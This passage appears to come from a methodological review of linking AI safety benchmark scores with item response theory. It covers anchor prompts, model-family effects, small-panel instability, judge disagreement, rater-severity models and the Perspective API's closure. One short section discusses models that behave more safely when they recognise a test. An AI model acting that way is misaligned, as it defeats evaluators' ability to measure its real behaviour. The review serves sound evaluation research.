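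Neither design has a clear advantage in precision. Suppose all items have a = 1 and each response adds 0.2 to the statistical information. With 60 models in each panel, the average difference in difficulty over 88 anchors has a standard error of about 0.04. With 400 prompts in each benchmark, the average difference in θ over 20 shared models also has a standard error of about 0.04. These standard errors include only the noise in individual responses. Anchors with DIF, or models whose safety differs between the benchmarks, would add error.

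But only shared models show whether the two traits agree. An open-weight model whose weights and settings are kept fixed also can't learn last year's prompts, so it is more stable than a public prompt whose difficulty may change with each generation of models. Finding enough suitable models may be harder, since Costa's calculations suggest that two or three dozen are needed to estimate the unit of the scale precisely.

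Anchor prompts are more useful when the original models are no longer available. For example, a benchmark may have stored responses from closed models that their developers have since withdrawn. Those models can't be run on a new benchmark, but the new benchmark could include some of the old prompts. An analyst with access to both old open-weight models and old prompts could link the benchmarks through each and compare the results. If the two links differed, drift in the anchor prompts would be one of the first things to check.

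### Public or secret anchors?

Public safety prompts enter training data. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* used 250 AdvBench requests to train models to refuse, which is a reasonable use of them. This training may make a model safer on those requests, but the improvement may not extend to the rest of the benchmark, which an anchor has to represent. If developers train on anchors, the corrupted link between benchmarks can make older models look less safe than they are. Near-copies make this worse because training on one prompt effectively exposes several.

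Examination boards deal with exposure by keeping questions secret and replacing them often. When Cook and Eignor wrote, the SAT had a new form at every national test date, and its organisers avoided reusing old forms where they could. Weber and colleagues also describe linking tests in a chain, with different anchors at each step. A leak then damages only one step, though every step adds its own linking error.

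If anchor prompts are secret, outsiders can't check whether they are harmful, whether the translations are correct or whether the judge scored the responses properly. Other researchers found the faulty Bengali prompt in MultiJail because they could read it. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because testing a closed model usually means sending every prompt to its developer's servers. The developer has more reason than anyone to want the anchors, and they are no longer secret from it unless it agrees not to keep them or train on them.

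Mixing public and secret prompts could at least reveal exposure. Suppose a benchmark has 40 of each, equally difficult for older models, and a new model passes 36 of the public prompts but only 30 of the secret ones. The gap of 15 percentage points is less than twice its standard error, so in a single model it could be due to chance. The same gap in ten unrelated new models would be strong evidence that the public prompts had become easier. The analyst could then link the benchmarks through the secret prompts alone, publish them afterwards for others to check, and write new ones for the next link.

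## Where do populations of language models break the assumptions?

Linking by item response theory assumes that an item's difficulty and discrimination are the same whoever answers it, apart from the scale's zero and unit. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommends the theory because AI systems could then be compared directly even if they took different sets of reasoning items. Spagliardi and colleagues, who calibrated six safety benchmarks, seem to contradict this assumption. They warn that their item parameters are specific to the models they evaluated and are not "intrinsic properties of the items themselves".

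The two positions are compatible, because the promise holds only if one curve describes how every group of models responds to an item. In that case, any group will give the same a and b, up to the constants A and B and estimation error. If the curve leaves something out, the omission affects the estimates of a and b, which then change from group to group.

Suppose the log-odds of refusing a harmful prompt are θ + 0.5k, where k is how well a model understands the slang in the prompt. An analyst who fits a curve with θ alone will find b = −0.5 in a family of models with k = 1, and b = 0.5 in a family with k = −1. Each value is correct for its own family. If the other prompts contain no slang, no choice of A and B can reconcile the two values of b.

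### Few models, many items

Examination boards usually have thousands of candidates and perhaps a hundred questions, whereas safety benchmarks have far more questions than models. Spagliardi and colleagues, for example, estimated two parameters for each of 11,435 SafetyBench questions from the responses of 29 models.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, simulated panels of 25 to 1,000 models answering 100 items. The standard errors of the item parameters a and b fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Sampling the same model repeatedly makes its results less noisy but does not increase N.

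Discrimination estimates can be unstable. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* randomly split its panel into two halves, calibrated each separately and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these items kept an average of only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. At those rates, an item with a = 4 in the first half would have a value of about 1.1 on AdvBench or 1.5 on HarmBench in the second. Some of this drop comes from the selection itself, because chance has inflated most of the highest values among several hundred noisy estimates.

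With a small panel, the estimate of an item's discrimination, a, can also grow without bound. This occurs when every model above some θ happens to pass the item and every model below it fails, because a steeper curve then always fits better. The researchers therefore added priors that pull discriminations and item intercepts towards moderate values. With these priors, the top 25 items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. An analyst who links benchmarks by the mean/mean method would need such priors, because that method calculates A from the discriminations.

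Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied the problem across 18,000 simulated conditions. They took item parameters and trait distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial responses from three common item response models, and compared four estimation methods:

- Marginal maximum likelihood, the classical method, averages over an assumed distribution of traits.
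- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters.
- Variational inference replaces those draws with a simpler approximation that is faster to compute.
- The pseudo-Siamese estimator is a neural network.

The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable methods could give unreliable item parameters and model rankings when the panel was small or its traits were not normally distributed. The artificial responses came from item response models. Real responses never follow such a model exactly, so they should be even harder to analyze.

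Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran into this kind of problem with about 100 real models. When they fitted two- and three-parameter curves by variational inference, the prior outweighed the data, so they had to switch to another method.

### Clustered traits and near-universal refusal

Many estimation programs assume that traits follow a normal distribution, with most models near the middle. A safety panel may instead contain one cluster of models trained to refuse and another of models without that training. Models in capability panels can also cluster together. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) names poor separation among the top models as one reason to doubt current benchmarks.

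When models cluster by ability, the data can't locate an item's difficulty within the gaps between clusters. Suppose 30 models have ability θ = −1.5 and another 30 have θ = 1.5, and two items have discrimination a = 3 and difficulties b = −0.3 and b = 0.3. The lower cluster passes the items 2.7% and 0.4% of the time, and the upper cluster 99.6% and 97.3% of the time. In each cluster, the expected number of passes differs by less than one between the items. The panel's results therefore don't distinguish the items, although a model with θ = 0 would pass the easier one 71% of the time and the harder one 29% of the time.

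Near-universal refusal is an extreme case of skew. Without a prior, there is no finite estimate of θ for a model that passes every item, or of difficulty for an item that every model passes. Analysts usually discard such items, but an item with a single failure is hardly more informative. If 76 of 77 models pass, an average model's log-odds of passing are about 4.3. The difficulty is then about −4.3 if a = 1 and −8.7 if a = 0.5, and which value the software reports depends largely on which model failed.

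Takayama and Shimizu describe the same instability in MMLU, where 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions had an estimated discrimination of zero. They warn that when an item's discrimination (a) is close to zero, its difficulty (b) becomes an unstable ratio, and one such item can dominate an average. A few safety prompts that nearly all models respond to in the same way could therefore determine a mean/sigma link.

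### Models from the same family

The usual standard errors treat each model as an independent draw, but language models often share a base model or training data, and some entries in a panel are nearly the same model under two names. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, calibrated MMLU on 1,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only 869 were distinct, and the panel contained 50 combinations of base family and size. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 36 of the 192 models are from Alibaba's Qwen family.

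Survey statisticians have a formula for the information that such clustering costs. If a panel of N models consists of families of m models each, and relatives' responses to an item have a correlation of ρ (rho) after allowing for θ, the panel is worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 192 models in 16 families of 12 and ρ = 0.2, that is 60 models. The value of ρ is invented, but even a modest correlation is expensive when families are large.

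Random splits hide this problem because they put related models in both halves. When Paquin and Jain calibrated two random groups of 500 models separately, the item difficulties correlated at 0.992. This shows that 500 models are plenty for estimating difficulties in that mix of families, but it is little evidence that the estimates would hold for a family outside the mix. The split-half results for AdvBench and HarmBench have the same limitation.

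Paquin and Jain also tested for differential item functioning (DIF) between families using the Mantel–Haenszel method, which compares the odds that models of similar ability from different families pass an item. Compared with Llama models, at least moderate DIF appeared in 42.9% of items for Mixtral models, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. Robust linking methods assume that most anchor items work the same way in both groups, and the Mixtral and Solar figures are close to half.

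On MMLU's high school government and politics questions, Takayama and Shimizu found another sign of differences between model families. Models with similar average scores fell into separate bands of estimated θ, and one band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. The bands nearly merged when they weighted each question by its discrimination. But estimated θ depends on that same weighted average, so this follows from the calculation and doesn't show that the families respond alike.

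Those results all come from a knowledge test. On safety benchmarks, modeling all of HarmBench with a single trait also produced some DIF between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the effect of language on safety varied between developers. The size of the problem for refusal prompts is still uncertain, partly because most developers contribute only a few models to each panel.

### Prompts that fail together

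Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems systematically violate local independence, the assumption that only θ connects a model's responses to different items. They say an observed score contains the model's true performance, random error, and shifts caused by the item's wording, the sampling settings and the context, such as a system prompt. Theories of human testing treat such shifts as noise, but a system prompt that makes a model more cautious affects its answers to many items in the same direction.

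Wording causes a similar problem. Jo and Wilson point out that a benchmark usually phrases each question only one way, so the effects of phrasing can't average out within an item. If a benchmark's makers wrote all their prompts in one style, a model that handles that style poorly would fail more of them than its θ predicts.

Psychometricians often check local independence with a statistic called Q3, which Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. For each model i and item j, the analyst subtracts the predicted probability of passing from the actual result:

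d_ij = Y_ij − P_ij

Q3 is the correlation between two items' values of d across the panel. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each of two prompts. Its values of d are both −0.8 if it fails both prompts and both 0.2 if it passes both. Q3 is near zero for unrelated prompts and equals 1 for exact copies if every model gets the same result on both.

Q3 is hard to use as a general screen when the panel of models is small. With 60 models, its standard error is about 0.13, and a benchmark of 400 prompts has 79,800 pairs. Even if every pair were independent, roughly 800 would have a Q3 above 0.3 by chance. A better approach is to search the text for similar prompts first and calculate Q3 only for those pairs. AdvBench would be a sensible place to start, since nearly half of its prompts have near-copies.

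Items that are nearly copies of each other make estimates of θ look more precise than they are, as they do with a set of anchors. Their estimated discriminations can also be too high, because responses to them agree more closely than the trait they measure would explain.

Items can depend on each other without being copies. Paquin and Jain note that MMLU questions on the same subject share a topic, source and format, and say the effective number of independent items is closer to the 57 subjects than to the 14,042 questions. When they accounted for this dependence in a regression of difficulty on text features, the standard errors grew by a median factor of 1.65. SORRY-Bench has a similar structure, with ten instructions in each of 44 categories.

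### Later models and other languages

Item parameters can also change between generations of models. Paquin and Jain recalibrated MMLU separately on 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, and 606 more recent ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.832, below the maximum of 0.967 expected given estimation error. Some questions had therefore become easier or harder relative to the others.

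Training on the test questions may be one reason. Guessing may be another. MMLU questions have four answer options, but the two-parameter curve falls to zero, so it fits weak models badly. Either way, a curve calibrated on the early panel would give inaccurate estimates for the later models. The change could be larger for public safety prompts, because developers have good reason to train their models to refuse them.

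Dhar and colleagues kept the models the same and changed the language. They tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on Global MMLU in seven languages. They fitted item response models separately in each language and compared how the item parameters ranked across languages. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of languages.

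| Parameter | Model fitted | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Rasch | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Difficulty | Two-parameter | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Guessing | Three-parameter | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | Two-parameter | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |

Difficulty carried over moderately well between languages, but discrimination hardly carried over at all. On MGSM, Kendall's W, which measures agreement across all the languages at once, was 0.526 for difficulty and 0.185 for discrimination in the two-parameter model. Unrelated rankings in 11 languages would give about 0.09. Calibrations on separate halves of the panel agreed well within each language, so estimation error was probably not the main cause of the disagreement between languages.

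Individual language pairs vary widely around these averages. On MGSM, the Rasch difficulties correlated at 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Dhar and colleagues used a set of anchor items to trace the instability to particular items whose difficulty shifted in translation, rather than to a uniform effect of each language.

They then tested whether the most informative half of the items would rank new models in the same order as the full benchmark. On Global MMLU, the median rank correlation was 1.00 when the Rasch model chose the items, 0.83 with the two-parameter model and 0.69 with the three-parameter model. A curve with more parameters can fit one set of conditions better but generalize worse to others. This is another argument for using the Rasch model with a small safety panel, though an indirect one, because both benchmarks test capability. Science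 questions in Global MMLU were also more stable than the rest, and safety prompts, which depend more on culture and law, may be less stable than both groups.

### Measuring whether a link depends on the models

DIF concerns single items. An analyst also needs to know whether the finished link would be different for another group of models. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced a measure of this, the root mean square difference (RMSD). Let e(x) be the score on benchmark Y that the overall link gives for a score of x on benchmark X, and let e_g(x) be the score from a link computed on group g alone. If w_g is the group's share of the panel and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y in the whole panel, then

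RMSD(x) = √(Σ_g w_g [e_g(x) − e(x)]²) / σ_Y

The result is in standard deviations of Y, so 0.15 means the group links typically differ from the overall link by 15% of a standard deviation. To get one value for the whole range of X scores, the analyst averages the squared differences over the distribution of those scores before taking the square root.

Two invented families, Alder and Birch, have equal numbers of models. Both families average 70% on X, but Alder averages 60% on Y and Birch 50%. Within each family, the standard deviation is 10 points on both X and Y. Across both families, Y has a mean of 55% and a standard deviation of 11.2 points, because the gap between the families adds to the spread. Linear equating gives the following results.

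| Score on X | Alder link | Birch link | Overall link | RMSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 40 | 43.8 | 0.46 |
| 70 | 60 | 50 | 55.0 | 0.45 |
| 80 | 70 | 60 | 66.2 | 0.46 |

A Birch model that scores 80% on X gets a converted score of 66% on Y, while its own family's link gives 60%. Invariance fails because the families have the same average score on X but differ by ten points on Y. Dorans and Holland show that when the group links are parallel lines, the measure depends only on such differences between the groups' standardised averages.

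This can happen even when the benchmarks are highly correlated. If X and Y correlated perfectly within each family, their correlation across both families would be 0.89, the same as the correlation between the HarmBench and SORRY-Bench traits. The response data behind that correlation are public, so anyone could compute one link from the Qwen models and another from the rest.

The RMSD weights each family by its share of the panel, so it can fall while the error for a small family grows. If the panel had nine Alder models for every Birch model, the RMSD at x = 70 would fall from 0.45 to 0.29, but the error for a Birch model would grow from 5 points to 9. An analyst should therefore report each family's difference as well as the RMSD.

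Testing organisations often call a difference important if it exceeds half a reported score unit, since rounding would hide anything smaller. For safety scores rounded to whole percentages, the threshold in this example is 0.5/11.2 = 0.045, about a tenth of the RMSD.

von Davier, Manalo and Rijmen (2008), in *Theoretical and Empirical Standard Errors for Two Population Invariance Measures*, show how much data such a judgement needs. They compared links for men and women on a 40-question licensing exam, with more than 5,000 candidates for each form. The RMSD never exceeded 0.05, which was below the threshold of 0.07. At most scores, however, its confidence interval extended above the threshold.

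The standard error of the summary measure was about 0.10 with 500 candidates and 0.04 with 2,500. If it follows the usual 1/√N rule, it would be about 0.3 with 60 models. Different people took the exam's two forms, so the error should be smaller if every model takes both benchmarks. Even then, a small panel of models could reveal a failure as large as the one in the example but could not confirm that a link is invariant.

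### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave more safely when it recognises a test. Suppose the models used to link two benchmarks recognise the prompts in a well-known public benchmark but not those in a new private one. They will behave more safely on the public benchmark, and the link will correct for the difference as if the private prompts were harder. A model that recognises neither benchmark would then get the wrong converted score. If models recognise both, the link may be accurate, but only for behaviour under test.

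Person-fit statistics can catch some of these cases by checking how improbable a model's pattern of passes and failures is for its θ. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used system prompts to make models overly cautious on HarmBench. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the method flagged at least 80% of runs where the caution applied only to certain prompts, but 35% of runs where it applied to all of them.

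Uniform caution is also the more serious problem for linking. It raised θ by a median of 1.69, and the resulting pattern looks like that of a stricter model. The researchers detected 84% of these runs by comparing θ with an earlier estimate for the same model. This comparison works only if the earlier estimate came from ordinary behaviour, which nobody can assume for a model that has always recognised the benchmark.

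### Priors, family effects and better panels

Priors are the easiest remedy to apply. They stabilize estimates from a small panel by pulling them toward typical values, which makes unusual items look more ordinary than they are. They also can't correct for a prompt that works differently in one model family, because that error would remain in a panel of any size.

An analyst can model such differences by giving each item an extra difficulty τ for each family, much as Zhang and colleagues did for each language. Estimating τ requires several models from each family, or the analyst will mistake one unusual model's behavior for a family trait. As with languages, the analyst still needs anchors or an assumption about the average τ. The analyst will have no estimate of τ for a new developer's first model.

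Holding out families tests how well the calibration would work for such a developer. The analyst calibrates the items without one family, estimates its models' θ from some of their answers and predicts their other answers. Repeating this for each family shows whether the item parameters hold for new families, which random splits can't show. But this measures the problem without fixing it, and a panel with ten families provides only ten such tests.

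An analyst could also design the panel better by choosing a few models from each family, spreading them across the range of θ, and including both old and new ones. This reduces skew and stops one developer from dominating the link, but it leaves fewer models. Choosing one model for each of the 50 combinations of family and size in Paquin and Jain's panel would cut it from 1,000 models to 50. By the 1/√N rule, the nominal standard errors would grow by a factor of about 4.5, although the larger panel was less precise than its nominal standard errors implied because related models are not independent.

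More detailed response data could make up for some of the loss. Takayama and Shimizu combined pass-or-fail results with the probabilities that models assign to the correct answer. Their simulation started with pass-or-fail results from 100 models. Adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item parameter estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with pass-or-fail results. This method suits multiple-choice tests if the developer makes the probabilities available. A refusal can take many forms, so it has no single probability. The nearest equivalent is the share of safe responses over repeated samples.

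An analyst can't settle which models a link should represent by designing a better panel. An examination board knows roughly who will sit its next paper, but developers keep releasing new language models, and nobody has a list of them to sample from at random. Even a link estimated from a balanced panel of today's models may not fit the next model family.

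## Can scores from different judges and scoring rules share a scale?

Every entry in a response matrix is a judge's verdict, so the judge is part of the test. Suppose a model answers a question about picking a lock with an apology, followed by vague but usable advice. A string-matching judge detects the apology and records a refusal. A classifier detects the advice and records a safety failure. If the advice is rated 3 for convincingness and 2 for specificity, the StrongREJECT rubric gives it 0.375, a partial success for the person asking. In an item response model, the same prompt scored in these three ways is three different items.

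### How much judges disagree

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under an automated attack. One of the researchers also labelled the responses by hand and counted 48 successful attacks, or 4.6%. The eight judges agreed that 918 of the responses were not successful attacks and that 10 were, but disagreed on the other 112. The table compares four of the judges with the hand labels.

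| Judge | Labelled successes missed | Other responses counted as successes | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's rate is only one percentage point above the rate from the hand labels, yet the two agree on just 13 successes. Similar rates can therefore come from very different judgments of individual responses. One person wrote the hand labels, so they are a reference point rather than a definitive record of which responses were harmful.

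In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) ran seven judges on about 563,000 responses. Agreement among the judges, measured by kappa, was only 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the judges used the same language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, one with StrongREJECT's rubric and the other with a prompt for classifying responses as safe or harmful. The kappa between them was 0.03. The judges with SORRY-Bench's and AILuminate's instructions ran on different language models but had a kappa of 0.67. In this comparison, the instructions and scoring rule seem to have mattered more than the model that applied them.

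Two capable models can agree fairly well when they answer the same question about a response. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, a 2026 study of rephrased harmful requests, Claude and GPT-4o judged whether each of 250 responses contained usable harmful content. Claude marked 21 as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 19, with a kappa of 0.67. A string-matching detector labelled fewer than 1% of the study's responses unsafe. Judging by string matching may also have produced one of the three factors found among eight safety benchmarks.

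Replacing a judge with a newer one can change the scores too. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested eight language models as judges of answer quality on four datasets. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases within two model families, only two showed a clear improvement, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. No judge was best on every dataset, and the latest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its verdicts on one dataset when the two answers swapped places. Safety verdicts may be more stable than these judgements of quality. Still, leaderboard maintainers who upgrade their judge should rescore the old responses, because the old verdicts may no longer apply.

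### Why a toxicity score is not an item score

Toxicity benchmarks combine many scores into the one they report. The original results of *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) are out of date, but later benchmarks adopted its two metrics, the expected maximum toxicity and the probability of toxic output. Suppose a model writes five continuations of a prompt instead of the original 25, and the Perspective API gives them toxicity scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The first metric averages the highest score from each prompt, which is 0.6 here. The second counts this prompt as toxic because at least one score reaches 0.5.

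Both metrics describe a whole benchmark, so they don't show which prompts are difficult. An analyst could instead use each prompt's maximum toxicity, or whether any of its continuations was toxic, but both depend on the number of continuations. If each continuation has a 3% chance of being toxic, the chance that a prompt produces at least one toxic continuation is 14% with 5 continuations and 53% with 25. When Gehman and colleagues let GPT-2 write without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100.

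An item response model needs an entry for each pair of model and prompt, and the entry's meaning must not depend on the number of continuations. One option is to treat each continuation as a separate attempt at the item, so the five scores above become four passes and one failure. Another is to average the scores, which gives 0.26. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* reports such an average for the whole benchmark, along with the expected maximum. Both options require the individual scores, which nobody can recover from a published maximum.

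If researchers have kept the continuations but scored them at different times, they must rescore them all with one version of the classifier. Before rescoring, they should cut the continuations to the same length, because a longer text has more chances to contain something toxic. If a study published only summary figures, researchers must generate new continuations from the models.

### The Perspective API's changes and closure

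Researchers have had difficulty using a single version of the Perspective API because Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, did not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts of *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023, and the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

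They also rescored the saved outputs of 37 models on the HELM leaderboard, which was then about six months old. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its texts were the same. The leaderboard had combined scores from different versions of the API, so some models tested earlier had looked too toxic compared with those tested later.

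Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that leaderboards keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the earlier models need rescoring. The control texts work like anchor items, but they reveal changes in the judge rather than differences between panels of models.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the API will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate to a replacement. After that date, nobody will be able to score new continuations on the old scale. Researchers could compare a new model's toxicity with an older model's only by scoring both models' continuations with another classifier, so they would need to have kept the older model's continuations or be able to generate them again.

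In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the API. To preserve a fixed baseline, they published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. An analyst could score the same texts with a new classifier and build a concordance between the two sets of scores, which would be a single-group design with texts in place of candidates.

The concordance might depend heavily on which texts it was based on. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive word that the API scored at 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English, so a concordance based on English texts could be badly wrong for Hindi ones. Hartmann and colleagues also found no available replacement for the API that has fixed versions and a clear definition of what it measures.

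Even the old scores are harder to interpret than they look. Gehman and colleagues read a score as the probability that a text is toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If only 5% of a model's continuations are toxic and the classifier otherwise works equally well on them, a score of 0.8 means about a 17% chance of toxicity, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 is a convention.

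### Models for graded and continuous scores

A rubric with several grades contains more information than a pass or a failure, and the graded response model can use all of it. If higher grades are safer, the chance that a response gets at least grade k is

P(Y ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

The graded response model is the two-parameter curve with a separate difficulty for each step up the scale. Suppose a response gets 0 for full compliance, 1 for partial help and 2 for a safe answer, with a = 1, b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 1. An AI model with θ = 0 gets at least grade 1 on 73% of responses and grade 2 on 27%, so 46% get exactly grade 1. A judge that counted partial help as a pass would report a pass rate of 73%, and one that counted it as a fail would report 27%.

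The choice of cut-off had a similar effect on real data. One of the judges that Wan and colleagues tested rated harm from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% if they counted ratings of 3 or more as successes and 1.3% if they counted only ratings of 5. For another judge, which rated harm from 0 to 10, the cut-off made little difference because most ratings were near one end or the other. A graded model doesn't need a cut-off, but it does need enough responses at each grade to estimate the steps between grades.

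StrongREJECT scores look continuous but have only nine possible values, so they suit the graded model. A toxicity classifier can give any score between 0 and 1, which calls for a continuous-response model. A simple one is

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a(θ − b) + e

Here s is a safety score, such as 1 minus the toxicity score, and e is a normally distributed random error. A toxicity score of 0.2 gives s = 0.8, and the left-hand side is 1.39. A score of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite log-odds. If a judge gives many responses exactly 0, an analyst can model whether a response scores 0 with an ordinary pass-or-fail curve and use the continuous model for the remaining scores.

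### A severity term for each judge

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989, adds a term for the judge. For pass-or-fail verdicts it is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b − λ

where λ (lambda) is the judge's severity. A positive λ lowers the log-odds of passing by the same amount for every model and every prompt. Versions for graded scores also subtract a threshold for each grade.

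Three invented models, Cedar, Elm and Fir, each respond to 100 prompts of equal difficulty (b = 0). A strict judge and a lenient judge both score Cedar's responses. Only the lenient judge scores Elm's, and only the strict judge scores Fir's.

| Model | Pass rate, strict judge | Pass rate, lenient judge | θ after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 60% | 80% | 0.90 |
| Elm | not scored | 75% | 0.61 |
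| Fir | 65% | not scored | 1.11 |

Cedar's pass rates correspond to log-odds of 0.41 and 1.39. Both judges read the same responses, so the difference of 0.98 must come from the judges. If we set their average severity to zero, λ is 0.49 for the strict judge and −0.49 for the lenient one. Adding λ to the log-odds gives θ = 0.90 for Cedar with either judge, 0.61 for Elm and 1.11 for Fir. Fir is therefore estimated to be safer than Elm, although its pass rate is ten points lower. We would expect the lenient judge to pass 83% of Fir's responses.

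The correction depends entirely on Cedar. If one benchmark had used only the strict judge and another only the lenient one, we couldn't separate the judges' severity from the difficulty of the prompts. This is easier to fix than a lack of shared prompts, because each judge can score saved responses from the other benchmark, but it takes more than 100 responses. With 100, the severity difference would have a standard error of about 0.3 if the judges' verdicts were independent, and Elm and Fir are only 0.5 apart. The error is smaller when the judges mostly agree about individual responses.

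Because of that agreement, adding judges also provides less information than adding prompts. Verdicts on the same response all depend on what it says, so treating them as independent makes the estimate of θ look too precise. Repeated verdicts from the same judge add even less. When Yang and colleagues took the majority of five verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 model instead of a single verdict, its accuracy on one dataset rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

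*A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) describes hierarchical rater models, which handle this dependence by giving each response an unobserved true grade. One part of the model predicts the true grade from θ, and another predicts each judge's verdict from the true grade.

There is good evidence that language-model judges differ in severity. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four judges on the same items, first with a strict rubric and then with a lenient one. Depending on the judge, between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts changed, and at least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe. Because this share varied by judge, an analyst would need a separate λ for each combination of judge and rubric.

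### Item response studies of judges and raters

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, 2026) applied the many-facet model to human raters. They used an OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters scored news summaries from 19 sources, mostly different versions of language models. The raters gave each summary up to 7 points each for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Agreement between raters was poor to moderate, and some raters were consistently harsher than others.

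T5 had the highest average rating of the language models. After correcting for differences between raters, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of those two models had received many of its ratings from severe raters.

The new ranking is tentative, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. They fitted the model separately to each source of summaries because they could not estimate a joint version. Separate fits have separate zero points unless something links them, so part of the change in ranking could come from differences between those zero points. Raters' estimated severity also varied between sources, which a single λ per rater would not capture.

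In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used the graded response model to examine seven language-model judges. They gave each judge its original instructions and three slightly altered versions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They estimated separate discrimination and threshold parameters for each version, but a single θ for the quality of each text. They then checked whether the spread of θ within each rating stayed similar across versions, and whether at least 70% of the variance in θ reflected real differences in quality rather than estimation error. They compared judges with human raters only if the judges passed both checks.

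This approach tests whether a judge is consistent, but a consistent judge can still be much too strict. Choi and colleagues use a prior that gives θ a mean of zero. If an analyst fits each judge separately with such a prior, most of a judge's overall strictness appears in its thresholds, and θ stays almost unchanged. To compare strictness, the analyst has to fit the judges together, with one θ for each response.

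*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) puts language models and people on one scale. Nine models answered ten questions about each social media comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. Human ratings had already fixed the comments' positions and the questions' difficulties. All nine models flagged hateful content more readily than the median human rater. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less, with a correlation of 0.52. Switching to a more capable judge could therefore change the severity of the judging as well as its accuracy.

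The study also shows that agreement is not enough, because the nine models agreed well with each other on the violence question even though its five answer options did not work as an ordered scale. The graded response model would not have revealed this problem, because it forces its thresholds into order. In a many-facet Rasch model, the thresholds can come out in the wrong order, which is a sign that the analyst should merge some of the grades.

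*LLM judges on trial*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends Bayesian regression models that estimate judge effects and model performance together. These can handle binary verdicts, grades and counts, and their uncertainty estimates can include uncertainty about the judge. The institute also warns that language-model judges tend to favour outputs from their own model family. A judge's severity then depends on which model it is scoring, so a constant λ can't remove the bias.

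### When judges define harm differently

A severity term can correct for a constant difference in strictness, but not for a different definition of harm. Either could explain why Cedar's 100 responses have two different pass rates.

| Verdicts | Same definition, different strictness | Different definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges pass | 60 | 45 |
| Only the lenient judge passes | 20 | 35 |
| Only the strict judge passes | 0 | 15 |
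| Neither passes | 20 | 5 |

In both columns, the strict judge passes 60 responses and the lenient judge passes 80, so the severity terms calculated from the pass rates are the same. But in the last column, the strict judge passes 15 responses that the lenient judge fails. Random errors could explain some of these. If most concern one topic, the judges probably define harm differently there, and a model's converted score will depend on how it handles that topic.

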